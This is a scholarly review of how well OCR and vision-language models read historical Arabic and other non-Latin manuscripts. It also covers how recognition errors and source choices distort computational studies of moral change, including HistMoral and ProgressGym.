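*When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (Farazi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches on eight Arabic datasets: Tesseract, a widely used conventional program; vision-language models alone; and the same models correcting Tesseract's output using the page image. None of the systems had been trained on these collections, as is usual for an archive with no transcriptions. The figures are character error rates in percent, so lower is better.

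| Pages | Tesseract | Best vision-language model | Best model correcting Tesseract |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean synthetic print | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Aged printed books | 33.1 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| Manuscripts, 19th–21st century (Muharaf) | 69.2 | 70.4 | 60.6 |
| Manuscripts in Maghribi script | 72.2 | 63.9 | 75.8 |

Correction helps when Tesseract's output is accurate enough for the model to work from, but hurts when that output is misleading, as with Maghribi, the North African style of Arabic writing. West African scribes used related styles, so a workflow that succeeded on printed books from Qatar may not work for a library in Timbuktu. Even on Muharaf, where correction helped overall, it made 44% of lines worse and 36% better. The average improved because the gains were on longer lines.

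Common ways of cleaning up an image can also increase recognition errors. On Muharaf, sharpening lowered one model's error rate from 70.4% to 67.2%, but reducing noise or converting the page to pure black and white raised it, probably by damaging dots and thin strokes.

Error rates of 60% or more make a transcription useless for nearly any purpose, but these came from fairly small models. El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger one in *ATHAAR*. They transcribed 3,893 lines from 24 scientific manuscripts copied between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. Thirteen of the manuscripts contain the same chapter of an astronomical treatise by al-Biruni, so researchers can compare handwriting across nearly identical text. The team favoured copies that were not online, to reduce the chance that a model had been trained on them.

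Google's Gemini 3 Flash had character error rates of 16% to 22% on these lines. Two expert transcribers working separately differed on only 2.6% of characters. Gemini's word error rate was higher, at 54% to 64%, because one wrong dot makes a whole Arabic word wrong. A reader could probably understand the general meaning of such a transcription, but a program that counts words would miss more than half of them.

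CHURRO's error rate was between 59% and 120%. A rate can exceed 100% if the output is much longer than the original. These results are much worse than its 77.5% similarity score on Arabic, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because CHURRO was trained on whole pages and El Jamiy and colleagues gave it single lines. Gemini also failed badly at times. In one 11-character line, a scribe had stretched a pen stroke for decoration, and Gemini produced 4,037 characters.

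Error rates can be much lower when a system is trained on enough transcriptions from the collection it will read. *Does a Modern-Handwriting Warm-Up Help Historical Arabic OCR?* (Almarshad, Alamri et al., 2026) cites a published error rate of 8.6% on the Muharaf dataset for a system trained on that dataset's own transcriptions. Muharaf has more than 24,000 transcribed lines, though, and most archives have none.

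Modern handwriting is easier to collect, so Almarshad and colleagues tested whether a model should be trained on it first. The results of their first four attempts ranged from 17.6 points fewer errors to 14.5 points more. Both extreme results had flaws. In one attempt, the model learned more slowly in the stage after this initial training, and the other started from a model that may already have been trained on the test data. The remaining two attempts showed almost no effect.

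A controlled experiment then compared different kinds of training in equal amounts. Training on modern handwriting gave an error rate 2.4 points higher than extra training on the same historical pages, but only about 0.6 points higher than training on a separate set of historical pages. Most of the 2.4-point difference therefore came from repeating the same pages. Every version of the model still got about 80% of characters wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a better model. It gives archives no reason to expect that modern handwriting can replace transcriptions of old pages.

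Two of the three Arabic teams also found problems with dates. In Almarshad and colleagues' small sample of transcribed lines, the transcriptions kept the words around a date but replaced the numbers with plausible but wrong digits. Farazi and colleagues asked a model to extract the date, author and title from 16 manuscript pages. The model filled in every field for every page with pieces of the main text. When they told it to leave a field empty unless the page gave evidence, it returned no dates.

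### How recognition errors change counts of moral words

A single misread or faded dot can turn a moral word in an Arabic text into an unrelated one. The word for "slave", *ʿabd* (عبد), differs from the very common word for "at" or "with", *ʿinda* (عند), only in whether the middle letter's dot is below or above the line. The word for freeing a slave, *ʿitq* (عتق), becomes *ʿunuq* (عنق), "neck", if one of the two dots on its middle letter fades.

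Text recognition software can misread a word as another real word, which a spellchecker can't catch. *A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* (2021) gives the English example of "word" misread as "work". Misreadings that aren't real words are easier to repair. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), which compares "slave" and "servant" in nineteenth-century American newspapers, cites "slove" for "slave". For that study, software listed similar-looking words, and people then decided which were misreadings. Recognition software can also split words in the wrong place. These splits made up 54% of the errors in the books that *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021) examined.

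To see the effect on a trajectory, suppose that Arabic writers in two periods used *ʿabd* equally often, 1,000 times in a sample from each. The earlier sample consists of manuscripts with a character error rate of 20%, and the later one of clean print with a rate of 3%. These figures are invented, but they are close to the rates above. If errors fall at random, a three-letter word survives when all three letters do:

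- manuscripts: 1,000 × 0.80³ ≈ 512
- print: 1,000 × 0.97³ ≈ 913

The word seems to become 78% more common, though writers used it no more often than before. A researcher might wrongly conclude that writers grew more concerned with slavery as printing spread.

Real errors cluster on damaged pages, so the assumption that errors fall at random is only approximate, but it fits ATHAAR quite well. Words there average a little over four characters, so a character error rate of 19% should leave about 40% of words intact. In the test where Gemini had that character error rate, its word error rate implies that about 38% of words were intact.

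Quality filters can then make the distortion worse. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large open training collection and includes a tool that scores each document's recognition quality. A developer could use such a score to drop every document with more than 30% of its words wrong. With four-letter words, the printed documents would have about 11% wrong and the manuscripts about 59%. The filter would keep all of the print and none of the manuscripts, which would remove the whole earlier period from the corpus and reduce that period's count of *ʿabd* from 512 to zero.

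Filtering is often still the right choice, because badly garbled text harms a model. The developer should at least count what the filter removes by language and period, and could run better software on those pages before discarding them. A filter that looks for non-words would also miss *ʿinda* in place of *ʿabd*, since both are real words, so the most misleading errors may be the most likely to pass.

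Vision-language models make fewer visible errors than conventional software, but they rely more on predicting what a text says. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tested seven models on two scripts, including the Greek of scholarly editions. Vision-language models lost more accuracy than conventional software when the context no longer helped to predict the words. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), on historical Uruguayan documents, warns that relying on familiar language can become a liability when the page is badly degraded. IWAC adds that the models may standardise regional spellings and place names, and that their fluent output hides mistakes that older software would have left as obvious garble.

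A text recognition model that fills gaps with the likeliest words could be a serious problem for moral history. Unconventional opinions are less predictable than conventional ones, so the model will tend to make dissenters sound like their contemporaries. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Researchers could test it by blurring the moral words on clean pages with known text and checking whether models restore conventional judgements more accurately than unusual ones.

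### Scripts and documents without an adequate test

*A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (March 2026) finds that evaluation focuses on modern, Western and institutional documents. It reviews 13 major systems, several of which were trained on an archive of about 42 million pages released in lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Only three of the systems had numerical results for historical scans. One of these, olmOCR 2, scored 82% on old mathematical texts but 48% on historical scans in general.

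The survey's experiment used one page of a Black New York newspaper from 1837. Tesseract ran poetry together with civic reports, another program repeated strings of characters, and olmOCR 2 replaced some printed words with more likely ones. The experiment supports the complaint about layout, but the claim of a Western bias depends on the survey's tally of training data and benchmarks.

If anything, that tally overstates how much the benchmarks focus on historical pages. Of the seven it lists, only the Arabic KITAB-Bench is classed as mainly historical. Yet in Farazi and colleagues' breakdown of KITAB-Bench, only about 410 of the 3,760 samples seem to come from historical pages, and just ten of those are in the set labelled as historical books.

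Researchers filled some of the gaps in 2026. *Chronicles-OCR* (2026) covers seven historical forms of Chinese writing. *DDVR-Net* (2026) tests general-purpose models on historical pages in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, and requires them to follow each script's reading order and mark how visible each character is. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026) addresses the kind of handwriting that CHURRO and Gemini read worst, and *UniLipi* covers several scripts found in Indian manuscripts.

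By late 2026 the gap had nearly closed for print in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and most printed Sanskrit, and apparently for Bengali print too. It had narrowed for Arabic manuscripts, where the best general model got about 80% of characters right without special training. It was still very wide for Sanskrit and Khmer manuscripts and for Chinese newspapers, at least in the published tests. The general-purpose models in those tests date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

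Accuracy on one script is a poor guide to accuracy on others from the same region. On the Indian text images in *IndicVisionBench* (2025), which is not specifically a test of historical documents, Meta's LLaMA-4 had a character error rate of 7% for Marathi and 89% for Odia. The Marathi result may not hold for old documents, because Maratha officials kept many of their records in a different script, Modi.

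African material has the weakest coverage. A dataset of historical Ethiopic handwriting has existed since 2023, but CHURRO's comparison includes no Ethiopic pages. There seems to be no public test for Ajami (African languages in Arabic script) or for early newspapers in African languages. An archive with such pages can't use published scores to tell whether software will read them. A test on CHURRO's scale would need only 30 carefully transcribed pages for each language, and the Ottoman experiment suggests that about 80 more could be enough to train a usable model for a single typeface.

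## Studies that trace moral change through word use

Researchers have traced moral change through word use mostly in English books and newspapers. Some studies cover Chinese, but they use different kinds of text and different measures, so their results are hard to compare with the English ones.

### From neighbouring words to a moral score

The simplest method is to count moral words. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, charted 304 moral terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. General moral words such as "good" and "evil" became rarer until about 1980 and then more common, while other groups of terms showed different trends. These counts show how often writers used moral language, but not what they approved or condemned with it.

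Xie and colleagues measured approval by whether "slavery" was closer to words for virtue or words for vice. For each decade, their method finds the average position of each list of words and turns the target word's distances from the two averages into a probability:

P(virtue) = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

Here d₁ is the distance to the virtue words and d₂ the distance to the vice words. A word with d₁ = 1.0 and d₂ = 1.2 has a 55% probability of being a virtue word. If the distances later change to 1.3 and 0.9, the probability falls to 40%. The same calculation can estimate whether a word is moral by comparing its distances to moral and neutral words. It can also estimate which kind of morality the word involves.

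The lists come from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists compiled to measure concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Six researchers thought of words for each, removed those that were only loosely related, and had four raters check the lists against sample passages. The resulting vocabulary is modern English, but *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* finds that moral words changed meaning between 1800 and 1990. A target word can therefore seem to change in moral meaning when only the words used to judge it have changed.

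### HistMoral

HistMoral, the 2026 system from Ramezani and colleagues, adds evidence from living people. It works in five steps:

1. It takes data from an experiment in which people saw a word and wrote down what came to mind. The dataset covers more than 12,000 English words, with 100 responses to each, collected between 2011 and 2018. "Smoking", for example, brought up "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad".
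2. It uses these responses to score each word. If M of a word's T responses are in the moral dictionary, its *moral relevance* is M/T. If P of those are positive and N negative, its *moral polarity* is (P − N)/2T + ½, so 0.5 is neutral. A word with 5 positive and 25 negative moral responses out of 100 has a relevance of 0.30 and a polarity of 0.40.
3. For each period of a dated corpus, it builds a network of words that often appear side by side. The strength of a link is max(0, log[p(a,b) / p(a)p(b)]), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance.
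4. BERT, a language model from 2018, reads the sentences from that period and turns each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers reflecting its context. The system averages these lists for each word.
5. A graph neural network, a program that learns from networks, combines each word's numbers with those of its neighbours. It learns to predict the human scores from recent text, and the researchers then run it on text from earlier periods.

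The last step assumes that the relation between word use and moral association was the same in the 1850s as it is now. Researchers can't test this directly because nobody collected word associations then. BERT was also trained on modern English text, so it may assign modern meanings to some old sentences.

Ramezani and colleagues applied the system to more than 20,000 concepts. Their main source was the Corpus of Historical American English, with about 400 million words from the 1850s to the 2000s. The corpus goes back to the 1810s, but they left out the earliest decades because those had too few documents. They also used 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007.

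The researchers tested the system on words it had not seen in training. Its scores from the historical corpus correlated with the human scores at r = 0.669 for relevance and r = 0.675 for polarity, so they account for about 45% of the variation between words. Results from the *New York Times* were slightly lower. For whole categories of concepts, the correlation for relevance was 0.744, compared with 0.565 when the researchers asked GPT-4o for the scores.

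These correlations only show that the system works on recent text, and the historical checks are weaker. Diseases and political leaders had higher moral relevance than random words or names, as earlier research would suggest. Countries and groups became more morally relevant, and more negative, in decades when they were at war, but the effects were small (about 0.15 standard deviations for relevance). The moral relevance of "Axis" rose sharply in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, possibly because of George W. Bush's phrase "Axis of evil".

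The wartime results also depend heavily on the source. The system scored "Axis" from how American writers used the word, and Japanese newspapers from 1942 would presumably have produced a much more favourable score.

According to the findings, disease terms became more morally relevant over the 150 years, while terms for gods, devils and ghosts became less so. Related concepts tended to change in similar ways. In the newer text, words that gained moral relevance in the *New York Times* also became more common in congressional speeches.

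In earlier research, people usually said they would pay less for things they considered immoral, but here products that gained more negative associations tended to rise in price. Ramezani and colleagues suggest several explanations, such as taxes on disapproved products or price rises that made people angry. If anger is the reason, the system may partly be measuring annoyance. But they controlled for how positive or negative the surrounding sentences were, and polarity correlated with that tone at only 0.445, so moral judgement and dislike are related in these texts but far from identical.

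### Growing moral concern in English books

In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) asked whether English writers had widened their "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare they care about. They chose 84 words in six groups of 14: family, ingroup, marginalized people, outgroup, animals and the environment. For each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s, they measured how much closer each word was to terms such as "care" and "sympathy" than to terms such as "neglect" and "apathy".

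Concern rose modestly overall, by 0.12 on a standardized scale (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). It rose more for marginalized people than for family and the ingroup, and by the end the language used about marginalized people was indistinguishable from that used about the ingroup. An upward trend of 0.08 remained when the marginalized group was excluded. Differences between groups were generally larger than changes over time.

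The trend remained after the researchers controlled for how positive the language was and how often each word appeared. They also found a similar trend in fiction and in the American historical corpus, using the smaller set of words available there. These similar trends make it less likely that the result comes from one unusual collection, though all three collections are in English and the fiction is part of the main one.

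Some of the words for concern are doubtful measures of sympathy because nineteenth-century writers often used "concern" to mean a business and "concerning" to mean "about". If the business sense became less common relative to the emotional one, the score could change even if people had not become more sympathetic.

The list of marginalized people is a bigger obstacle to using the method elsewhere. It includes "Arab", "Indian", "Chinese" and "Mexican", which makes sense for measuring how British and American writers treated outsiders. But in a Chinese corpus "Chinese" would belong in the ingroup, so a word-for-word translation of the list would not measure the same thing.

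### Chinese studies

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Model of Moral Change and Motivation in Chinese Society*, studied the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, from 1946 to 2015. They started with a Chinese moral dictionary of 15,371 words and ended up tracking 3,844 words. Most of their measures use word counts. For example, they scored each year's moral tone from 1 (entirely negative) to 5 (entirely positive) with the formula 4P/(P + N) + 1, where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative moral words.

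The score was above 3 in every year. It passed 4 after 1990, meaning positive words outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. It peaked in 2008, the year of the Beijing Olympics. Moral vocabulary was least varied from 1967 to 1972, during the Cultural Revolution. Before the economic reforms of 1978, the characteristic words were about patriotism and sacrifice, and afterwards they were more often about innovation, law and the environment.

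Wang and colleagues conclude that Chinese social morality developed in a healthy direction overall. The newspaper they studied is poor evidence for that, because its editors decide what to praise. A more positive tone in an Olympic year shows what the party wanted to celebrate. Some moral words also follow the news. For example, use of the term for earthquake relief correlated at 0.845 with economic losses from earthquakes.

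Zheng (2025), in *当代中国社会的道德变迁*, studied 64,600 tributes that relatives and friends posted on memorial websites between 2000 and 2021, a source much closer to ordinary families. The tributes describe people who died between 1950 and 2019. Zheng measured each tribute's similarity to word lists for four kinds of morality: self-development (such as diligence and learning), self-restraint (thrift), active kindness (generosity) and restraint towards others (honesty). People rarely criticize the dead, so the scores reflect which virtues a tribute emphasized rather than how good the person was.

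Self-development declined among people who died between 1950 and about 2005, then rose among those who died later. The other three rose and then declined. Zheng concludes that the turning point came in the 2000s, rather than with the reforms of 1978 as many scholars had assumed, possibly because goods remained scarce and collective values strong for many years after the reforms began.

Another possible explanation for the timing is the delay between a death and its tribute. The websites' tributes begin in 2000, so those for people who died earlier rely on older memories, while many of those for later deaths were written in fresh grief. This change would fall close to the turning point. Zheng adjusted for when each tribute was written and for differences between writers, but this may not remove the effect of the delay. There were also few early cases, with deaths in the 1960s making up 1.6%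 of the tributes before weighting to match national death statistics and 14.3% after.

The two studies suggest different turning points for the same country. In the *People's Daily*, more moral words changed in the period beginning in 1978 than in any other, about 25 years before the change in the tributes. The studies also use different measures, so the gap can't be attributed to the sources alone. Still, a researcher with only the newspaper would probably have dated the change to the reforms.

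*Surveying the Dead Minds* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that applies modern psychological questionnaires to classical Chinese texts. Software searches for classical Chinese quotations that resemble each English questionnaire item, and people remove the bad matches. A language model then measures how similar a historical passage is to the remaining quotations. This avoids comparing a modern translation of the questionnaire with a text that may be a thousand years older.

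Chen and colleagues trained the model on 21,539 paragraphs from 667 works and chapters with titles such as "filial piety and fraternal duty" and "sense of shame". They treated paragraphs with similar titles as morally similar, so the model learned partly from categories that Chinese writers had chosen. It outperformed methods based on single words in every test and GPT-4 in most. The questionnaires still cover concepts from modern psychology, such as individualism. The model is a measuring tool, and tracing how Chinese values changed would require applying it to dated passages.

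### What another language would need

The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Text | Moral standard | Data from living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting moral words | Word counts by year | Word list | None |
| Distances between words (Xie and colleagues; Leach and colleagues) | Dated text, even short fragments | Word lists | None |
| HistMoral | Complete dated sentences | Word list | Word associations |
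| Questionnaire matching (Chen and colleagues) | Dated passages | Questionnaire | Surveys that validated the questionnaire |

Many studies of English use Google's public data on word use in books, which consists of fragments of up to five words. *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution* lists the data's languages as English, German, French, Russian, Spanish, Italian, Hebrew and Chinese. The English data has more than 2,000 billion words and the Russian data has 90 billion. Researchers studying Arabic, Hindi or Swahili have to find or build another corpus. HistMoral needs complete sentences, so Google's fragments would not be enough in any language.

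Arabic has enough digitized text to trace moral change coarsely. When checking their results, Ramezani and colleagues excluded words that appeared fewer than 50 times in a decade. Their corpus averages about 25 million words per decade, so a word had to occur about twice per million words to be included. OpenITI has roughly 1.1 billion distinct words of Arabic. Spread evenly over 1,300 years, that is about 8.5 million per decade, and a word of that frequency would appear only 17 times in a decade but about 85 times in 50 years. A researcher could perhaps follow Arabic words for slavery by half-century, but could not see whether opinion changed in the 1840s or the 1860s.

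Bengali has suitable sources, but much of the text has not been transcribed. In *Mining Verbal Data from Early Bengali Newspapers and Magazines*, Auddy describes *Bāmābodhinī*, a monthly magazine for women that ran for sixty years from 1863. Auddy wanted to track words such as "child", "family" and "education" under successive editors to see how ideas about women's role changed. Three online archives held volumes of the magazine, all as page images. When Auddy tested text-recognition software on old newspapers with several columns, it produced unusable text. Newer models read Bengali print much better, so a project like this may now be possible if someone pays for the transcription and checking.

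A moral word list is harder to transfer to another language than software is. A simplified Chinese version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary has 590 words and phrases, according to *How social media expression can reveal personality*. Translating an English list preserves its compilers' ideas of what counts as moral. For instance, HistMoral's developers removed "father", "mother" and "family" because English writers often use them in non-moral contexts. Duties to parents are central to morality in Confucian writing, so removing the equivalent words there could discard some of the best evidence.

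A locally made word list also reflects its makers' choices. In the one Wang and colleagues used, about 800 of the 3,844 words concern obeying laws and rules, and only 28 concern respect for the elderly. That balance may work for analyzing a party newspaper but would work very poorly for a Ming dynasty family's rules of conduct.

Local lists do not always perform better either. In *Beyond English*, Cheng and Hale (2026) found that Chinese moral word lists did worse than translating the text into English and applying an English tool. They recommend human checking because even advanced models may miss cultural nuances. The result is encouraging for modern Chinese but less reassuring for old texts, because a translator has to choose modern English words for ideas that may have no close equivalent.

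Word associations may be the hardest requirement to meet. HistMoral is trained on text and human responses from roughly the same years, then applied to earlier text. Researchers can collect responses from speakers of modern Mandarin, Arabic or Bengali, but not for classical Chinese, which has no everyday speakers and was replaced by modern Chinese as the written standard in the early twentieth century. A system trained on modern Mandarin would have to account for that change before it could score an eighteenth-century text. Sanskrit and Ge'ez pose the same problem. The distance and questionnaire methods are more realistic for these languages.

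Long-term studies of moral word use seem much rarer for Arabic, Indian and African languages than for English or Chinese. The same methods could be used for these languages, but researchers would usually have to assemble the dated texts and a list of moral words first.

### Claims about American print and claims about humanity

HistMoral supports the conclusion that disease terms became more closely associated with moral words in American print between the 1850s and the 2000s. Ramezani and colleagues go a little further in saying that their results reflect the English-speaking population of the United States, most of whom never published anything. Showing that humanity came to see disease in more moral terms would require evidence from other languages.

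Wheeler and colleagues limit their claim to the "Anglophone world". Leach and colleagues also say that their conclusions apply only to English, yet they end their paper by saying that the results "support optimistic views of history". English books can show that writers used more sympathetic language about Indians over time, but not whether Indian writers' own moral circles grew or whether British officials treated Indians any better. Even within English, changes in the mix of books could also produce part of a trend.

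Ramezani and colleagues think their method could work across cultures because it draws on a psychological theory of widely shared moral intuitions. But even if all societies care about authority and fairness, how much they care about each may change in opposite directions. Qiu and colleagues face the same difficulty when they use language models to represent the values of whole centuries.

The best test would apply one method to several languages over the same years. In *Divergences in Cultural Approaches to Morality*, Bruns (2025) describes an attempt at this that Yiming Liu presented at a conference in July 2025. Liu compared moral circles in English, German and French books from 1800 onwards and in Chinese books from 1950. The patterns varied strongly between the four languages, though Bruns found the exact results hard to interpret from the talk. If the differences hold up, trends in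 English books will be a poor guide even to trends in French and German books.

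## Language models trained on past centuries

Studies of word use score one word at a time, but a language model trained on old text can answer questions. Researchers can therefore give models of different centuries the same questionnaire and compare the answers. ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues' 2024 system for developing progress alignment, does this for nine centuries. It seems to be the fullest attempt so far to learn a moral trajectory with language models. Nearly all of its text is in English, and the kind of text changes so much between centuries that part of the moral change it detects is probably just a change in sources.

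### ProgressGym's four sources

Qiu and colleagues gathered 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. The shares of text in this table are calculated from their document counts and average document lengths.

| Source | Documents | Average characters | Share of all text | Documents in English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 68.6% | 100% |
| Early English Books Online (EEBO) | 60,221 | 115,688 | 18.0% | 99.98% |
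| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 10.8% | 94.62% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 2.5% | 89.87% |

The Pile of Law consists mostly of American legal and government documents. EEBO has transcriptions of books printed in England, mostly before 1700. The Internet Archive books are those the Library of Congress uploaded, and Project Gutenberg is a volunteer library of out-of-copyright books.

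Qiu and colleagues report that 99.94% of the whole collection is in English. This is evidently a share of documents, so a short letter to Thomas Jefferson counts as much as a long German history. If documents in other languages are about as long as the English ones from the same source, English makes up about 99.2% of the characters. The other languages with enough text to appear in the published list are German, French, Dutch and Spanish. About half of the non-English text is in languages with too little text to be listed.

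A lack of digital text only partly explains why ProgressGym contains so little non-English text. The open Chinese books that Liu collected for Lüshi-1840 have more than four times as many characters as all the non-English text in ProgressGym. But if Qiu and colleagues had added all of these books, Chinese would still have made up less than 4% of ProgressGym's characters.

### A different library for each century

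PKU-Alignment, the Peking University group that hosts the dataset, displays ten of the dataset's earliest records. Five are by Snorri Sturluson, an Icelandic chieftain and historian, and are dated 1221. The other five are by the Italian theologian Thomas Aquinas and are dated 1254. All ten are later translations. Samuel Laing published the English version of *Heimskringla*, Snorri's history of the Norwegian kings, in 1844, so a model of the thirteenth century learns Snorri's values from Victorian prose. Two other works by Snorri are in Finnish, and the dataset labels their culture as Finnish. Anyone who used that label to check the collection's cultural range would therefore count an Icelander's views as Finnish.

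EEBO's texts begin in 1473, and they presumably supply most of the collection for the next two centuries. The Pile of Law includes letters by the founders of the United States and much later legal documents. The trajectory therefore starts with Icelandic and Italian authors in translation, continues with books printed in England, and ends largely with American legal prose. This kind of shift in a corpus's cultures, genres or sources is called *composition change*.

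Changes in the mix of texts could explain much of the trend in religion that Qiu and colleagues report. They had GPT-4 rate a random sample of passages on five themes, including religion and democracy, then trained a simpler program to predict those ratings and ran it on the whole collection. Religion peaked in the sixteenth century and fell steeply after the seventeenth. Qiu and colleagues connect the peak with the Reformation and the fall with the Enlightenment, and some of the trend surely is real. But sermons and devotional books are common in EEBO, and court opinions seldom discuss salvation, so replacing sermons with court opinions would make religion seem to decline even if people stayed just as devout.

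The program's accuracy is another problem. The usual measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a program that does no better than assigning every passage the average rating. For religion, R² was between 0.55 and 0.86 in each century from the thirteenth to the eighteenth. It was −0.05 for the nineteenth century and −0.20 for the twenty-first, so the program did worse than guessing the average. This may not matter if hardly any passages in those centuries mention religion, since there would be little variation to predict. That is more plausible for twenty-first-century legal documents than for nineteenth-century books.

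### Cleaning and translation

Before training, Qiu and colleagues filtered the text with fixed rules that removed 15% of the characters in an average document. One rule deleted sentences with a high proportion of non-alphabetical characters, because such sentences are often statistics or leftover formatting.

The paper doesn't define "alphabetical", and the definition matters a lot for non-Latin scripts. PKU-Alignment (2024) wrote ProgressGym mainly in the programming language Python. Python's built-in test for letters accepts Chinese characters and Arabic letters but rejects Devanagari vowel signs, so perhaps a third of the characters in an ordinary Hindi sentence would count as non-alphabetical. A test for the letters A to Z would reject all three scripts. The rule can't have done much damage to a collection with so little text in other scripts, but it would need testing before anyone added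 Hindi or Arabic.

Mistral-7B, a small language model, then rewrote the text in short pieces. Its instructions were to correct recognition errors, remove modern editors' notes, and translate old English and all other languages into modern English.

One published sample, from an English book of 1491, suggests how this can go wrong. It begins, "When one of the lucky ones shall die". The original appears to be William Caxton's treatise on how to die well, which opens, "When any of likelihood shall die", meaning anyone who is likely to die. The software seems to have rendered "likelihood" as luck, turning practical advice about deathbeds into a remark about fortunate people. A reader would probably notice something odd, but a language model would still be trained on the altered text.

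Correct translations can also remove evidence. In a sixteenth-century sermon, "charity" usually means Christian love. If the software replaces the word with "love", the model can't learn that English speakers once had a separate word for this virtue, but if "charity" is left in place, a modern model may interpret it as giving money to the poor. The Chinese term *xiao*, usually translated as "filial piety", covers obedience to parents, mourning for them and sacrifices to ancestors, and no everyday English phrase includes all three. Translating texts into one modern language makes the centuries easier to compare, but probably also makes their values look more alike.

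The translation step wasn't thorough. The Finnish versions of Snorri are still in Finnish, and several of the displayed books still begin with credits for the volunteers who transcribed them, though the instructions allowed the software to skip any passage it classified as not needing cleaning.

### Nine centuries, one Western questionnaire

For each century, Qiu and colleagues took two sizes of Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, and continued training them on that century's text. They then used about 3,000 questions and answers to teach the 18 resulting models to respond to instructions. GPT-4 had selected these examples as timeless and free of moral opinions.

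Starting from an existing model saves a lot of money and produces fluent answers. But Meta had already trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, mostly from the modern web. All nine centuries of ProgressGym text come to perhaps 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as much. The thirteenth-century model is therefore a twenty-first-century model with a little extra training on thirteenth-century authors.

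The researchers summarize each model's values as a list of 19 numbers, one for each dimension of morality or worldview:

φ(s) = Σ m(x) · L(x), added up over all questions x

Here m(x) is the average probability, over several wordings of question x, that model s chooses the first answer. L(x) is a list of ones and zeros showing which of the 19 dimensions the question concerns. The closeness of two models is the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

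The researchers began with 1,868 questions from three instruments and expanded them to 5,104, partly by having a language model write similar ones. All three instruments come from Western research:

- MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas that American computer scientists wrote for testing language models, covers ten rules such as "do not deceive". The rules come from the American philosopher Bernard Gert.
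- The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers the five concerns behind the Moral Foundations Dictionary. The theory owes something to fieldwork in India, but American psychologists wrote the questionnaire.
- The Integrated Worldview Framework sorts people into traditional, modern, postmodern and integrative worldviews. Its developers designed it to map opinion in the Netherlands and the United States and relate it to views on climate change.

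One worldview question offers four interpretations of a new discovery about the origin of the universe: God's purposeful creation, a mechanical universe driven by chance, another of humanity's many stories, or an evolving reality that is "both immanent and transcendent". A Buddhist scholar who held that the universe has no first beginning would find no suitable answer. A model of that scholar's century would still have to choose one, and its choice would be recorded in the vector as if it reflected Buddhist values.

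The questions don't fit the European past especially well either. GPT-4 was supposed to discard questions that depended on a particular period, but one published example is about a university student who missed a graded assignment and could lie to the professor about a family tragedy.

The 19 numbers compare the centuries only on issues that recent Western researchers found interesting. If Chinese writers changed their minds about how long a son should mourn, no dimension would measure that change directly. A questionnaire in modern English may still be unavoidable for a first attempt, and asking every model the same questions is the only simple way to compare them.

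### Three tasks and their scores

ProgressGym uses the century models as stand-ins for people and tests an AI on three tasks. In the *follow* task, the AI learns from the preferences of each century's model in turn and is scored on how closely its values match that century's. In the *predict* task, it learns from the same preferences but scores higher for matching the values of later centuries. In the *coevolve* task, the AI also influences the model that stands in for humanity. ProgressGym trains that model partly on the AI's answers and partly on those of the next century's model, then checks whether its values still develop as they did in the historical models.

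The experiments used two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate program to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the AI to give answers that program scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the AI directly on the preferences. With each method, the AI adopted either the current century's preferences or an extrapolation from past ones. First-order extrapolation uses a simpler assumption about how preferences change than second-order extrapolation does. The table gives the best result for each combination.

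| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current preferences, RLHF | 4.28 | 23.25 | 38.65 |
| Current preferences, DPO | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation, RLHF | 6.24 | 27.16 | failed |
| First-order extrapolation, DPO | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation, RLHF | 6.75 | 29.49 | failed |
| Second-order extrapolation, DPO | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

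In the failed runs, training had damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer answer questions. Similar breakdowns probably explain some of the low RLHF scores, since a round without usable answers scores zero in the first two tasks.

An AI that made no predictions and adopted the current century's values scored best in the predict task. Extrapolation improved the score in the coevolve task with DPO, but only by about two points. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

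The DPO scores also suggest that the century models hardly differ. In all six DPO runs, including the three with lower scores, the predict score is between 4.50 and 4.57 times the follow score. If values had changed much from one century to the next, an AI that closely matched the present should have scored worse when compared with the future. The nearly constant ratio suggests that matching the present and matching the future were almost the same task.

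High scores are also easier to get than they seem, because none of the 19 numbers can be negative, which makes even unrelated lists fairly similar by this measure. Two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75, which would earn 6 of the 8 points in the follow task. The results table doesn't include an AI that wasn't trained on the century's preferences, so it's hard to say how much of the 7.03 came from that training.

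### Weak historical values and limited cultural range

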